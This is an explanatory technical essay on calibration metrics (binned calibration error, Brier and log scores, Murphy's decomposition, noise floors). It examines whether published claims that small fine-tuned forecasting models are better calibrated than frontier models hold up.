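# Statistical traps in claims that small fine-tuned models are better calibrated than frontier models

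## Calibration, its scores and the claim under examination

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) reported that a language model with 14 billion parameters gave better calibrated forecasts than o1, then one of OpenAI's most capable models. The small model had been further trained on questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Across 1,265 questions about real events, its probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 0.062, compared with 0.093 for o1.

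The small model is a fine-tune, an existing model trained further on data for one task. o1 was a frontier model, one of the most capable general models of its time. Most frontier models are closed, meaning that the company keeps the model on its own machines and sells access through an API (a programming interface). Turtel and colleagues guess that o1 is ten to a hundred times larger than their own model. If a model that small does give more trustworthy probabilities, it has considerable practical value, because a cheap model with meaningful confidence can handle the easy cases and pass the doubtful ones to a person or a larger model. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) states more cautiously that the result "suggests, but does not establish" that the design of the training reward can partly make up for size.

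A good deal hangs on what "better calibrated" means, and on which number stands in for it.

### Ten forecasts

Calibration is agreement between stated probability and observed frequency. Of the answers to which a well-calibrated model gives 70%, about 70% are right. The table holds ten invented forecasts of yes-or-no events, where an outcome of 1 means that the event happened. (When a model answers questions instead of forecasting, the outcome is 1 if its own answer is right.)

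| Forecast | Stated probability | Outcome | Squared error | Log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0 | 0.01 | 0.105 |
| 2 | 10% | 0 | 0.01 | 0.105 |
| 3 | 10% | 0 | 0.01 | 0.105 |
| 4 | 10% | 1 | 0.81 | 2.303 |
| 5 | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.693 |
| 6 | 50% | 1 | 0.25 | 0.693 |
| 7 | 90% | 1 | 0.01 | 0.105 |
| 8 | 90% | 1 | 0.01 | 0.105 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 | 0.01 | 0.105 |
| 10 | 90% | 0 | 0.81 | 2.303 |
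| Mean | 50% | 0.5 | 0.218 | 0.662 |

One of the four 10% forecasts came true, as did three of the four 90% forecasts. These results suggest overconfidence at both ends, but four forecasts at each level are far too few to establish it. Even if each event in the 10% group had exactly a 10% chance, at least one of the four would happen about a third of the time.

The usual summary is the binned calibration error, which most papers call expected calibration error or ECE. Sort the forecasts into bins by stated probability, take the gap between mean confidence and observed frequency in each bin, and average the gaps with each bin weighted by its size:

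$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\bar p_b - \bar y_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of forecasts in bin $b$, $n$ the total number of forecasts, $\bar p_b$ the mean stated probability in the bin and $\bar y_b$ the share of its events that happened. With one bin for each stated value, the ten forecasts give 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.12. Real forecasts take many values, so someone has to choose the bins. Some authors use bins of equal width, while others, including Turtel and colleagues, put equal numbers of forecasts in each bin. The choice of bins changes the result, and the estimate is also biased on a finite test set. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2022) found that this bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models.

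The Brier score does without bins. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The ten forecasts score 0.218. The log score takes the negative logarithm of whatever probability the forecaster gave to the thing that actually happened:

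$$\text{Log} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left[\,y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\,\right]$$

The log score here is 0.662, against 0.693 for always answering 50%. The squared error and the log score differ mainly in how they treat confident mistakes. A forecast of 0% for an event that then happens scores 1 under the squared error and infinity under the log score, so a single such forecast makes the average log score infinite.

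### Why binned calibration error is not a proper score

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability $q$ and writes down $p$. The expected squared error is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The forecast doesn't affect the second part, and the first is zero only when $p = q$. Someone who believes the probability is 70% expects a penalty of 0.21 for writing 70%, and 0.25 for writing either 50% or 90%. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the general definition. A scoring rule is proper if stating one's true belief always gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other forecast gives a worse one. The Brier and log scores are both strictly proper.

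Some rules that look reasonable fail this test. Under absolute error instead of squared error, the same forecaster expects to lose 0.42 by writing 70% but only 0.30 by writing 100%. Anyone who trains or selects forecasters on that rule will end up with ones who overstate their confidence.

Binned calibration error has the opposite flaw of favouring forecasts that carry no information. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on classifier uncertainty, points out that a classifier can reach zero error by ignoring its input and giving every case the same average probability. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) prove a stronger result in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*: replacing every forecast in a set with the set's average forecast never increases the calibration error, whatever the outcomes. For binned error, this is because a constant forecast puts every case in one bin, where overestimates from some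 of the original bins cancel underestimates from others before the absolute value is taken.

Hartline and colleagues give an example of how much worse a truthful forecaster can score than an uninformative one. The true probabilities in it lie anywhere between one third and two thirds. A forecaster who always says 50% has a calibration error that shrinks towards zero as the test grows. A forecaster who knows and states every true probability has an unbinned calibration error of at least one third, because no two forecasts are the same and each is compared with a single outcome of 0 or 1. Binning reduces the gap, because nearby forecasts then share an observed frequency, but the constant forecaster still never does worse. Hartline and colleagues also construct a calibration measure without this defect, but published comparisons of language models overwhelmingly report the older one.

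The ten forecasts show the same thing on a small scale:

| Forecaster | Binned calibration error | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| As issued: 10%, 50%, 90% | 0.120 | 0.218 | 0.662 |
| Always 50% | 0.000 | 0.250 | 0.693 |
| Moved to the observed frequencies: 25%, 50%, 75% | 0.000 | 0.200 | 0.588 |

The forecaster who always says 50% has zero calibration error but does worst of the group on both proper scores. A fine-tuned model that had learned only how often the answer to its test questions is yes could therefore beat a well-informed frontier model on calibration error.

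### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score has the opposite drawback for anyone interested in calibration alone, because it mixes calibration with other things. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to separate them. If the forecasts take a few distinct values $P_k$, each used $n_k$ times and followed by the event with frequency $\bar y_k$, and if $\bar y$ is the overall frequency of the event, then

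$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(P_k-\bar y_k)^2}_{\text{calibration}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(\bar y_k-\bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{outcome uncertainty}}$$

The calibration term, which meteorologists call "reliability", is similar to the binned calibration error but squares the gap in each bin. Resolution measures how well the forecasts sort likely events from unlikely ones, and it is subtracted because better sorting improves the score. Outcome uncertainty depends only on how often the event happens and is largest when it happens half the time. For the ten forecasts, the equation is 0.018 − 0.050 + 0.250 = 0.218.

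Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* explains calibration and resolution as differences between scores. The calibration term is how much the score would improve if the forecaster replaced each stated probability with the frequency of the event when that probability was stated. In the table above, this is 0.218 − 0.200 = 0.018. The resolution term is the difference between the score for always stating the overall frequency and this corrected score, 0.250 − 0.200 = 0.050. For the log score, the same subtractions give a calibration term of 0.074 and a resolution term of 0.105.

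When real forecasts are binned, the three classical terms add up only approximately to the Brier score. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe showed in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* that variation within the bins adds two further terms. In their example of 4,928 sea surface temperature forecasts, the sum of the three classical terms exceeded the true Brier score by up to 25% when there were few bins.

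Calibration is also easier to repair than resolution. If a forecaster's 90% forecasts come true 75% of the time, statisticians can recalibrate them with a conversion table fitted on held-out data. No such table can help a forecaster who can't tell likely events from unlikely ones. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert state the general rule that statistical correction can in principle always enforce reliability (calibration) but can never improve resolution. So if a small model beats a large one on calibration error alone, its lead is on the property that is easier to fix.

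The split also explains why a Brier score alone does not measure calibration, though some papers use it that way. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 closed models and treated a lower Brier score as better calibration. Its most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, got 82.7% right. A model with that accuracy that stated 82.7% confidence in every answer would score 0.143, and a model that was right half the time and stated 50% confidence in every answer would score 0.25, although both are perfectly calibrated. Outcome uncertainty is the same for two models forecasting the same events, so it drops out of the comparison, but it can differ when each model states confidence in its own answers.

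### Where the confidence comes from

All of these formulas take a probability as given, and there are several ways to get one out of a language model.

Verbalized confidence is a probability that the model writes out when asked. For instance, ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked for a letter from A to D and a number from 0 to 100.

Token confidence is based on the probabilities a language model assigns to tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can read off the probability of the chosen letter. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, divide this probability by the total probability of all the permitted answers, so that probability on irrelevant tokens doesn't count. For open-ended questions, they show the model its own answer, ask whether it is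 correct, and divide the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

This probability means something different when a model reasons in writing before it answers. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues drew 64 responses per question from three small open models on two datasets. The models gave the final answer token a probability above 0.99 in 94.6% to 99.9% of the responses, whether or not the answer was right. They argue that the reasoning has already determined the answer by then, and the last token only copies it.

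A researcher can also ask a model the same question many times and count how often each answer appears. If 14 of 20 responses give the same answer, the confidence in that answer is 70%.

All closed models can state their confidence as a number, and anyone willing to pay for extra calls can measure agreement between repeated answers, but token probabilities (logprobs) have become scarce. As of October 2025, Anthropic's documentation for its OpenAI-compatible interface lists the request for them as ignored and the reply field as always empty. For OpenAI, the evidence comes mostly from users on its developer forum. A post in the thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* dates their absence from reasoning models to o1-preview. Later threads, *GPT-5.1/5.2* and *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, describe GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 returning them with reasoning switched off. The documentation page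 for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists reasoning levels from "low" to "max" but no "none", so that model probably doesn't offer token probabilities. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a Google user reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash returns them but Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash do not. Yaldiz and colleagues still describe token probabilities as mostly available through APIs, but they cite a source from 2023.

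The owner of a small open model can use whichever measure of confidence works best. With a closed rival, testers can usually use only the confidence stated in its output or an estimate from repeated sampling, which they have to pay for.

### Calibration against the truth and "faithful" calibration

So far, calibration has meant how well a model's confidence matches the facts. Some researchers use "faithful" calibration to mean how well a model's stated confidence matches its own consistency. A model that gives the same answer in 19 of 20 tries and states 95% confidence is faithfully calibrated, even if the answer is wrong.

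A model's stated confidence can be faithful to its own behaviour without being calibrated against the truth, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a model never changes its answers to a set of hard questions and is right 60% of the time. If it always states 100% confidence, it is perfectly faithful but badly overconfident. If training on past results teaches it to state 60%, it becomes well calibrated against the truth but is no longer faithful, because its answers still never change. ffrench-Constant and colleagues concede that a written probability in their own benchmark may partly reflect the wording of the prompt or the model's habit of following instructions, rather than any underlying uncertainty. Claims that a fine-tune is "better calibrated" nearly always concern the truth, so "calibration" alone has that meaning from here on.

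### Why a fine-tune might really be better

There are good reasons to expect some of these claims to be true. Turtel and colleagues trained their model by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the high-reward ones more likely. Their reward was the negative squared error, $-(p-y)^2$, which is the Brier score with its sign flipped. The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by reporting the true probability.

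GRPO, a standard algorithm for this kind of training, samples several responses to a question and divides the differences in their rewards by the standard deviation within that group. After this division, the score is no longer proper. Suppose an event has a true probability of 90% and the two sampled forecasts are 90% and 100%. The 100% forecast scores 0.01 better if the event happens and 0.19 worse if it doesn't, so the 90% forecast scores better on average. But the division makes gains and losses count equally, which favors the 100% forecast because it scores better nine times in ten. The trained models showed this bias toward extreme forecasts. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of forecasts fell below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0 or 1, compared with 7.9% without the division.

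Ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers can also help, at least with token confidence, because it minimises the log score, which is strictly proper. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-4B, and its mean calibration error over seven tasks fell from 0.163 to 0.034. Yaldiz and colleagues used only 500 training questions per task and reduced a 1.7-billion-parameter model's calibration error from 0.299 to 0.074 on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, and from 0.190 to 0.046 on a related test not used in training.

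Frontier models go through a lot of post-training that rewards something other than honest probabilities. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the better of two answers has a 70% chance of being right. A model that picks it 70% of the time gets an average reward of 0.58, while one that always picks it gets 0.70. Like the absolute-error rule, this reward pushes token confidence towards certainty.

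The measurements only partly support this argument. Xie and colleagues write in their abstract that GRPO and DPO, a method that trains on pairs of better and worse responses, degraded the reliability of confidence. Yet in their results, calibration error fell from 0.163 to 0.135 under GRPO and to 0.117 under DPO. They attribute the drop to accuracy rising while confidence stayed as high as before, and Yaldiz and colleagues explain a similar drop in their own models the same way. Qwen3-4B had also been through reinforcement learning before the experiment began, so it was not a clean baseline. The results do show that rewarding correctness leaves existing overconfidence largely in place, while supervised fine-tuning removes much of it.

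Both experiments compare a small model with an earlier version of itself. Neither includes a frontier model, and frontier models vary widely. In *Confidence Bench*, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had a Brier score of 0.103, while five of the 15 closed models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for random guessing with a stated confidence of 25%.

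## The published comparisons and what they measured

Five published comparisons, dated from May 2025 to November 2026, set fine-tuned models against frontier models. Each reports that a smaller model matched or beat much larger ones. Only three measured calibration against the truth, and one of those uses a different score for its headline result. A fourth measured faithful calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and its own consistency, and the fifth used a log score.

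### Two tests on Polymarket

Turtel and colleagues ran the largest of the forecasting tests. They trained a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, on about 110,000 questions. About 10,000 of these came from Polymarket, and a language model generated the rest. In the test, each model received a question together with news from before the forecast date. The test was a backtest, run after the events had happened, so the researchers had to keep later news away from the models. The trained model's figures are for an ensemble that took the median of seven runs per question.

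| Forecaster | Brier score | Binned calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained 14B model, ensemble of seven | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Same 14B model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Before fine-tuning, the 14-billion-parameter model already had a slightly lower calibration error than o1, although its Brier score was clearly worse. Fine-tuning then reduced its calibration error by 0.027.

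The trained model's ensemble beat o1 by 0.012 on the Brier score, and this lead seems to involve more than calibration. If the gaps are about the same size in every bin, the calibration term of the Brier score is close to the square of the calibration error, or roughly 0.004 for the ensemble and 0.009 for o1. The difference of 0.005 is less than half of the lead, so most of the lead would come from resolution. Polymarket's price beat the ensemble by 0.039, about three times the ensemble's lead over o1.

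The researchers also simulated each model betting against the market, with one share per question and a cent added for costs. The ensemble made a profit of $52 on an outlay of $433. o1 and the untrained model made smaller profits. Almost all of the ensemble's profit came from questions that the market priced between 40% and 60%. On those questions, its bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied (interval 8.0 to 15.7). When prices were near 0% or 100%, its bets did no better than chance.

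Lightning Rod Labs, the company behind this work, notes that a backtest is a weak basis for comparing models with the market, because a later article that slips into the prompt can help all the models equally but not the market price. The company therefore ran a live test. On 25 July 2025 it collected forecasts on every Polymarket question that was due to resolve within a month, had at least $1,000 in trading volume and had a price between 5% and 95%. The price filter removed questions that were nearly settled. A month later the company looked up the outcomes of the 251 questions.

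Lightning Rod Labs entered its own model, Foresight-32B, a version of the open model Qwen3-32B that it had trained by reinforcement learning on fewer than 10,000 examples, almost 70% of them synthetic. It compared Foresight-32B with o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, Claude Opus and the original Qwen3-32B, and none of the models saw the market price. Training improved the Brier score from 0.253 to 0.199 and the calibration error from 19.2% to 6.0%. Lightning Rod Labs reports that both results were the best of any model it tested. The market's Brier score was lower, at 0.170. Foresight-32B also led in five of eight subject categories, while o3 led in politics and business and Gemini led in questions about celebrities, though some categories had few questions.

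The company's third measure was profit, under a rule that a model bets only when its forecast differs from the market's by more than the model's own calibration error. A model with a lower calibration error therefore places more bets, so profit is a poor independent check on calibration. The post gives no uncertainty intervals and describes a product that the company sells, so it is weak evidence for the company's claims.

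The same group reports a similar result on other questions. In *Future-as-Label* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model scored better than a 235-billion-parameter one on log score, Brier score and calibration error. One of the paper's two test sets held 293 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting competition site. The larger model was an ordinary open model, so the result is more about size and training than about how small models compare with frontier models.

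### Ahead of four frontier models, behind a constant 50%

In both Polymarket tests, the models worked from material that someone else had gathered. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained a model to search for its own material as well as forecast. They started from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters that uses about 3 billion of them at a time. They trained it for one pass over 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions, with a reward based on the Brier score.

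For each question, the model had up to ten turns to search the web, read pages and look up economic data before submitting a probability. Three filters were meant to remove anything published after the forecast date. All 265 test questions resolved after the training questions. Each had a market price between 10% and 90% on the forecast date, which was 7 to 90 days before resolution. Four frontier models answered the same questions with the same tools and limits.

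The main measure was the soft-Brier score, which counts a missing forecast as 0.25. Afifi and colleagues also chose in advance a subset of 104 uncertain questions, those with market prices between 30% and 70%.

| Forecaster | All 265 questions | 104 undecided questions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained 35B model | 0.254 | 0.274 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.256 | 0.281 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.273 to 0.286 | 0.295 to 0.319 |
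| Market price | 0.189 | 0.232 |
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The paper's comparison omits the last row, a constant forecast of 50%, whose score follows from the definition. Every language model did worse than this forecast. Afifi and colleagues stress that the trained model's lead over Opus 4.5 grows from 0.002 on the full set to 0.007 on the undecided questions, and they take this to show where training helps. Between the same two sets, the trained model's deficit against the constant forecast grows from 0.004 to 0.024.

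A little algebra shows what a score above 0.25 implies. Write each forecast as 50% plus a deviation $d_i$, so that a forecast of 80% has a deviation of 0.3. The Brier score is then

$$\text{Brier} = 0.25 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i d_i^2 - \frac{2}{n}\sum_i d_i\left(y_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The first sum is the penalty for moving away from 50%, and the second is the gain from moving in the right direction. A score above 0.25 means the penalty exceeded the gain. If a forecaster multiplies every deviation from 50% by a factor $s$ below 1, the penalty is multiplied by $s^2$ and the gain by $s$, so the penalty shrinks faster. For any forecaster above 0.25, the best $s$ is less than one half. All five models would therefore have scored better if they had moved every forecast halfway towards 50%.

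When all the competitors are this overconfident, the one with the least extreme forecasts has an advantage, whether or not its research is any better. The trained model may have won for this reason. It had the lowest calibration error of the five, and training reduced that error from 0.185 to 0.128. The untrained model submitted forecasts for only 79% of the questions and the trained model for nearly all, so the two figures do not cover quite the same questions. Even 0.128 is about twice the error that Turtel and colleagues reported for their model, though calibration errors from different question sets are hard to compare, and a smaller test inflates the error even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster.

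The ranking also depends on the decision to hide the market price. Afifi and colleagues hid it because models that can see the price tend to copy it, and the test would then measure copying. In a separate run with the price visible, the models scored between 0.186 and 0.215, close to the market's 0.189. Hiding the price worsened the frontier models' scores by 0.055 to 0.075 each, but the trained model's by only about 0.04. Subtracting these differences from the main results gives the trained model roughly 0.21 and Opus 4.5 between 0.18 and 0.20, which would put Opus 4.5 ahead. The test without prices is the relevant one for forecasting events that have no market, but few Polymarket users are doing that.

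The trained model's cost saving is much clearer than its lead in accuracy. Each of its forecasts cost about 1.1 cents, compared with about 24 cents for Opus 4.5, and the two models were almost equally accurate on the full test.

### Eight-billion-parameter models and faithful calibration

*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) reports that its 8-billion-parameter models outperform GPT-5 by an average of 37% on faithful calibration. This is the largest margin in any of the five comparisons, but the test's main score does not depend on whether the answers are correct.

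Their models write a confidence after each sentence of an answer. The researchers measure a model's confidence separately by sampling more answers to the same question and checking how consistently they repeat what the sentence asserts. They then score the match between stated and measured confidence from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect. The score, cMFG\*, is their revision of an older metric, which they found too sensitive to the distribution of a model's measured confidence. They averaged it over ten datasets, including trivia, science exams and competition mathematics, with 1,000 test questions sampled from each.

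The training had two stages. In the first, each small model learned from about 1,800 of its own answers, in which every sentence carried the confidence the researchers had measured by resampling. These examples came from all ten evaluation tasks. The second stage was reinforcement learning on 2,000 questions from a single dataset, PopQA, which asks about people and works, many of them obscure. This stage rewarded faithful confidence most, with smaller rewards for correctness and calibration against the truth. It also gave extra weight to good answers when the model had correctly predicted how faithful its confidence would be.

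Liu and colleagues emphasise that their models do well on ten tasks "despite training on a single dataset", but only the second stage of training fits that description. The first stage was meant to teach the output format, but it also showed the models what faithful confidence looks like on every task in the test. The frontier models instead had a special prompt and little or no room to reason before answering.

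| Model | Faithful calibration (higher is better) | Accuracy | Brier score of measured consistency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.70 | 78% | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.66 | 72% | 0.16 |
| GPT-5 | 0.61 | 69% | 0.19 |

The 37% is the ratio between the small models' scores in the first column and GPT-5's 0.61. The last column compares correctness with the measured consistency rather than with the model's stated confidence. In that column, the trained Qwen model ties with GPT-5, the trained Llama model is worse than both, and the two Gemini models are best. No column compares stated confidence with correctness, so the table doesn't directly show whether answers given with 70% confidence are correct 70% of the time.

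The Llama model's stated confidence is probably a poor guide to whether it is right, though the evidence is indirect. Its stated confidence closely follows its consistency, which has a Brier score of 0.26 in the table. The model was 41% accurate, so a constant confidence of 41% in every answer would get a better score, about 0.24. In an ablation in the same paper, removing the extra weight for self-prediction lowered the model's faithfulness to 0.77 but improved the Brier score of its consistency to 0.20.

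### Level with the frontier on a log score

Mantic, a forecasting company in London, makes a more modest claim for its fine-tunes. *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in March 2026, describes how Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will this event occur before this date?" The model has 120 billion parameters and is small only compared with its rivals. Jeen, Aitchison and colleagues also presented work on fine-tuning it in *Reaching the Frontier of AI Forecasting with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. The results that Afifi and colleagues quote from that paper match those in the post.

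The test used the Metaculus baseline score, a rescaled log score. A forecaster who gives probability $p$ to the actual outcome scores $100\,(1+\log_2 p)$, so a forecast of 50% earns 0 and complete confidence in the correct outcome earns 100. Training raised the model's average score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro's. The geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the actual outcomes rose from about 65% to 69%. A forecaster who gave every question an 18.8% chance of resolving "yes", the share of similar questions that did so in the previous tournament, would have scored 22.3.

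In a companion paper, *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) counted 113 questions in the same tournament and ran each model three times per question. They had no bootstrap intervals and treat the exact sizes of their differences as only indicative. The five models they compared, including the fine-tune, scored within a few points of each other.

Training and test questions also overlapped in time. The tests resolved between May and July 2025, and the training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025. No question appears in both sets, but the fine-tuned model learned from outcomes during and after the test period, while the other models' knowledge ended before the tournament began. The effect may be small, because a reward after each forecast conveys little about particular events. Afifi and colleagues ruled out this effect by using only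 test questions that resolved after all the training questions.

Much of the performance came from Mantic's system, which researches each question in advance and gives the model tools for building a probability distribution. Without the research and tools, training added 3 points instead of 7, and the trained model never reached the score that the untrained model got with them. The comparison is therefore between models inside Mantic's system, and only the fine-tuned model had been trained in it.

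The companion paper makes a stronger case for using the fine-tuned model in an ensemble. Averaging GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro gained at most 0.6 points over the better of the two, because their forecasts are similar. Adding the fine-tuned model gained about 2.7 points, and the best mixture gave it 56% of the weight. Aitchison and colleagues chose the weights on the same 113 questions they used for scoring, so the gain is probably somewhat inflated. Still, a model can improve an ensemble because its errors differ from the other models' errors, even if it is no better calibrated.

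Thinking Machines Lab's *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent (Guest Post with Mantic)*, published on 24 November 2026, reports Mantic's newer result, for a fine-tune of Inkling 2 Small that does its own research. Mantic describes it as roughly as accurate as Claude Fable 5.2 at medium effort, at one fifteenth of the cost per forecast. The test used 200 numerical questions from Mantic's own platform, Metaculus, and the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi. All had forecast dates after 15 September 2026, Inkling 2 Small's knowledge cutoff. Accuracy was measured by mean log score, which reflects both calibration and resolution, so models with equal scores can differ in calibration.

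Frontier models also helped train the new model. Its reward combined the log score on the actual outcome with its expected score if a reference forecast were correct. Mantic made the reference forecasts by running several frontier models on the same question, so the fine-tune learned partly to agree with the kind of models it would later be compared with. This weakens any suggestion that a small model reached the same level by training on outcomes alone, though it is a sensible way to get cheap forecasts.

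Mantic combined the rewards in this way because single outcomes are noisy. In a simulation of 250 outcomes, an overconfident forecast beat a perfectly calibrated one 60% of the time, although the calibrated forecast scored much better on average. The same noise affects tests, and there are few good questions for making tests larger. Of about 848,000 numerical questions that resolved on Metaculus, Polymarket and Kalshi in 2026, Mantic kept about 3,900 after removing duplicates, unsuitable subjects such as sports and crypto prices, and low-quality questions. For training, it used a pool of 45,000 questions that language models had generated from the news.

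### How the figures change in later accounts

Afifi and colleagues summarise the earlier work by Turtel and colleagues as a model reaching parity with o1 on accuracy "while halving its calibration error". The published figures show a smaller improvement. The trained model's calibration error was 0.062, which is one third lower than o1's 0.093. If "its" refers to the small model before training, the error fell by 30%, from 0.089. The phrase probably comes from the May 2025 preprint, whose abstract described the two models as matched on accuracy and gave the trained model a calibration error of 0.042, less than half of o1's. By the journal version of November 2025, the calibration error had risen to 0.062 and the Brier score had improved slightly.

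The Foresight result changed more. The original post says GPT-5 was not included because it came out after the live test had begun. Lightning Rod Labs' *Prediction Market Betting*, a later page on the company's site, nevertheless compares GPT-5 with Foresight-32B on the 251 live questions. It reports a Brier score of 0.207 for GPT-5 and 0.199 for Foresight-32B, and calibration errors of 16.1% and 6.0% respectively. Both accounts can be true if the company ran GPT-5 on the questions afterwards. In that case, GPT-5 did not forecast on 25 July alongside the others, and its results did not come from the strictly forward-looking test that the original post describes.

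The later page also describes the calibration error as "69% lower" than GPT-5's, but the drop from GPT-5's 16.1% to Foresight-32B's 6.0% is 63%. The 69% figure matches the drop from the untrained Qwen model's 19.2% in the original post. The later page also states that frontier models lost money in the simulated trading, whereas the original post reported a profit for o3. Its headline describes the rivals as "100×" the size of Foresight-32B, while the original post estimated 10 to 100 times. Foresight-32B ranks first in both accounts, but each change makes its lead look larger or clearer.

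The table sets out all five comparisons, with Mantic's two experiments in separate rows.

| Comparison | Fine-tune | Test | Measure | Fine-tune's result | Frontier model's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues (2025) | 14B, DeepSeek-R1 family | 1,265 Polymarket questions, backtest | Binned calibration error; Brier score | 0.062; 0.190 | o1: 0.093; 0.202 |
| Lightning Rod Labs (2025), GPT-5 figures from its later page | Foresight-32B | 251 Polymarket questions, live | Binned calibration error; Brier score | 6.0%; 0.199 | GPT-5: 16.1%; 0.207 |
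| Afifi and colleagues (2026) | 35B, 3B active | 265 Polymarket questions, backtest without prices | Soft-Brier score | 0.254 | Claude Opus 4.5: 0.256 |
| Liu and colleagues (2026) | Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B | Ten datasets, 1,000 questions from each | Faithful calibration, higher is better | 0.84 and 0.83 | GPT-5: 0.61 |
| Thinking Machines Lab with Mantic (March 2026) | gpt-oss-120b | 113 Metaculus questions, backtest | Baseline score, higher is better | 45.8 | Gemini 3 Pro: marginally lower |
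| Thinking Machines Lab with Mantic (November 2026) | Inkling 2 Small | 200 numerical questions from four platforms | Mean log score | Roughly equal | Claude Fable 5.2, medium effort: roughly equal |

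## Theory and simulation: how binned calibration error misleads

Foresight-32B's calibration error of 6.0% is the lowest in any of the published comparisons, but a perfectly calibrated forecaster could easily have scored worse on the same 251 questions. By chance, the observed frequency will be a little above the mean forecast in some bins and a little below it in others. The formula takes the absolute value of each gap, so the gaps add up instead of cancelling, and even a perfectly calibrated forecaster gets a positive score. That forecaster's average score is the noise floor.

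### The noise floor

Take a bin of $n_b$ forecasts from a perfectly calibrated forecaster. An event with probability $p$ has an outcome of 0 or 1, with variance $p(1-p)$. If $\sigma^2$ is the average of $p(1-p)$ over the bin, the gap between mean forecast and observed frequency has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{n_b}$. Unless the bin is very small, the gap is also roughly normal. The mean absolute value of a normal variable centred on zero is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80, times its standard deviation, so

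$$E\left|\bar p_b-\bar y_b\right| \approx 0.80\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n_b}}$$

With $B$ bins of $n/B$ forecasts each, and about the same $\sigma$ in all of them, the weighted average over the bins is

$$\text{noise floor} \approx 0.80\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{B}{n}}$$

Quadrupling the number of questions halves the floor, and quadrupling the number of bins doubles it.

Papers rarely report $\sigma$, but you can estimate it from the Brier score. A perfectly calibrated forecaster has an expected Brier score equal to the average of $p(1-p)$, which is $\sigma^2$. Foresight-32B's Brier score was 0.199, so if it was well calibrated, its $\sigma$ was about 0.45.

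With ten bins, the floor for 251 questions is then 0.80 × 0.45 × √(10/251), or about 0.072, which is higher than the reported 0.060. Lightning Rod Labs' post does not state how many bins the company used. Five bins would give a floor of 0.051 and fifteen a floor of 0.088. Under the same normal approximation, individual scores scatter around the floor with a standard deviation of about $0.60\,\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.017 here and does not depend on the number of bins. With either five or ten bins, 0.060 is within one standard deviation of the floor.

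So the live test could not distinguish Foresight-32B from a perfectly calibrated forecaster. That is a good result for the model, but we can learn little from it about how large the remaining error is. A forecaster whose true gap was 3 percentage points in every bin would score about 0.076 on average with ten bins, which is hardly different from 0.072. GPT-5's 16.1%, on the other hand, is about five standard deviations above the ten-bin floor, which is too far to be noise, whatever else may explain it.

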